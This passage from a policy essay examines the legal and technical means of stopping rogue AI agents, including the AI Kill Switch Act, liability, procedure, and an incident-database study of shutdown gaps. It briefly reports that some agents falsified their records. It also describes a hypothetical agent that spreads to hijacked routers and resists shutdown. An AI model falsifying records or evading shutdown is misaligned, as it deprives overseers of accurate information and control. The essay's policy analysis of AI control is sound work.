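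Any new statute would also have to define "agent" or avoid the word. *Mind The Gap* (2026) finds no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI. It warns that a definition limited to the most autonomous systems would leave out simpler agents that can still plan and carry out several steps with tools. The small program on the routers might fall outside such a definition. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act does not define an agent. The paper takes the omission to be deliberate and considers agents to meet every part of the Act's broad definition of an AI system.

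### Who pays for a vague definition

Suppose Congress passed a law that allowed a cloud company to disable "rogue agents" but didn't define them. A company that used the law would have to guess how a judge would later interpret "rogue". If the judge decided that it meant ownerless and the agent turned out to have an owner, the company could lose its legal protection even if the agent had looked dangerous. If the company waited and the agent attacked a hospital, the hospital could argue that the company should have disabled it.

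A sensible company would probably rely on its contract rather than the new law, because the contract may excuse a reasonable mistake and limit what the customer can recover. The volunteer's neighbour, or a security researcher who found the agent on somebody's router, would have no such contract. If they misjudged whether the agent met the legal definition of "rogue", disabling it could be a computer crime.

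An official finding could remove much of this risk. If an authorised official found that a particular agent met a defined test, the law could protect anyone who followed the resulting order, even if the finding later proved wrong. That protection should not cover carelessness in carrying out the order, which was Microsoft's mistake in the No-IP case.

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill before the U.S. Congress, provides for a finding by the Secretary of Homeland Security but has no clause protecting a company from its customers' claims if it complies. The company would have to rely on its contracts or argue that federal law left it no choice.

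Protecting the company would leave the loss with the agent's owner or the people who relied on the agent, unless the government paid them. They might also have trouble finding out what went wrong, because under the bill, freedom of information laws would not cover non-public information that companies submit. Requiring the government to pay for mistaken findings would give officials a reason to check carefully, though it might also make them hesitate in an emergency.

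### What a classification procedure has to decide

Aviation offers a model for who should decide. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two fatal crashes, before anyone had established their cause. It lifted the ban in November 2020, after specifying the repairs each aircraft needed. An agency with technical staff could likewise order a short pause of an agent, and a judge could decide on anything longer or permanent. Leaving the decision to the company that runs the agent would be worse. Perez criticises existing AI rules for often letting the regulated company judge whether it has crossed the threshold, and an ownerless agent has no company to make that judgment.

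Officials should need proof about the particular agent they want to disable. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the Interior Department banned deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the ban, objecting that the department had assumed every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. An order against every copy of a popular open-weight model would face the same objection. In the four-location example, officials should have to show what connects the copies, such as a shared wallet or credentials. They should look for records that the agent couldn't change, because OpenAI's agents falsified some of theirs in July. Pausing an agent should require less proof than deleting it, as Seymour suggested for botnet cases.

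The cloud company, the volunteer and the delivery company should all have a chance to object. The *AI Kill Switch Act* would give a hearing only to the company that received the order, which would be a serious weakness if the delivery company were a customer and its lorries were carrying medicine. If nobody claims a copy, the court could appoint an outside expert to argue that the agent was harmless or that a milder measure would work. Otherwise the judge would hear only from the people who want to disable it.

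The objections may have to come after the pause, as they would under the bill. But the bill sets no end date for an order. A pause could instead lapse after 14 days unless a judge renewed it, the same period the FBI had under each PlugX warrant.

Even a pause can be dangerous if officials don't know what the agent is doing. Perez gives the example of an oil train parked near Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in 2013. Firefighters put out a fire in its locomotive and, as railway instructions directed, shut down the engine, which had been supplying the air brakes. The train later rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. Before stopping the delivery company's copy, officials should ask what depends on it and whether somebody can take over its work.

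Finally, somebody has to preserve enough of the agent to undo a mistake. Perez says the *AI Kill Switch Act* is the only proposal he examined that would require a company to keep the model's weights and telemetry. For the agent in the example, the weights may be the least important part, since a freely published model can be downloaded again, while the agent's memory, working files and wallet keys may exist nowhere else. A cloud company could save them by copying the virtual machine before shutting it down. Somebody would then have to keep that copy offline, because it might be a working copy of a dangerous agent.

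Deletion should wait until the time for objections has passed. Deletion is also hard to verify. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo company Everalbum to delete models built from face data it had collected without proper consent. The commission had to rely on the company's sworn statement that it had deleted them.

### Would better legal powers stop the agent?

Legal authority may not be the main obstacle. The botnet cases support Colgan and colleagues' complaint that current proposals neglect how to carry out a shutdown. Investigators could stop Coreflood and PlugX because both programs accepted commands from whoever ran the server they contacted. An AI agent may have no such channel, and a warrant can't create one.

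This matters less for some copies than for others. The cloud company can stop its virtual machine, and the volunteer and the delivery company can switch off their computers, without sending the agent any command. The 400 routers are harder to disable because the FBI would need another way into them, perhaps through the flaw that the agent used. In this example, the FBI could avoid having to access the routers by stopping the cloud copy that processes their requests, but that would fail if the agent had already connected them to another model.

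Perez's incident study is the best attempt so far to measure whether law or technology is the bigger obstacle to stopping an AI system. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, which held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. He set aside 80 to develop his coding rules and had two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently code the other 1,400. They recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and, if nothing did, whether stopping it would have been feasible. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental, leaving 1,213.

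Nobody stopped the system in 972 of these cases, or about 80%. In 340 of the 972, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but something was missing, which Perez classified as legal or institutional in 506 cases and technical in 126. But for agentic systems, technical gaps outnumbered legal ones 30 to five.

The two models agreed on whether AI was central in 91% of incidents, on what stopped the system in 80%, and on whether a stop was feasible in 60%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32 respectively, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Kappa can look low when most cases fall into one category, as they did here, but 60% agreement on feasibility is still weak support for fine distinctions. Perez settled disagreements through his own review and rules he had fixed in advance. He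 also re-examined 24 difficult incidents on which the models had agreed, and changed the coding in five.

There is no agreement figure for the split between legal and technical gaps, and Perez describes the breakdown for agentic systems as exploratory. The split also depends on his category rules, which automatically treated harms from deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps and so raised the legal total. Among the 30 technical gaps for agentic systems, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents. One of the study's technical gaps involved a Tesla on Autopilot whose cameras failed to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky, which is almost no help in determining whether a cloud company can close an agent's account.

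The study does not show that technology is the main obstacle to stopping software agents. The missing command channel is better evidence of that, at least for copies on hijacked machines. The 340 unused stops point to another problem, since somebody could have acted and didn't. A clear legal test might help if people held back for fear of liability, but the study did not measure their reasons.

Some engineers have proposed processors that stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator periodically renews their authorisation. Officials could then stop an agent by letting the authorisation expire, without a command channel or the host's help. This would not stop a small program on a home router, and somebody would still have to decide which processors to cut off and on what evidence.
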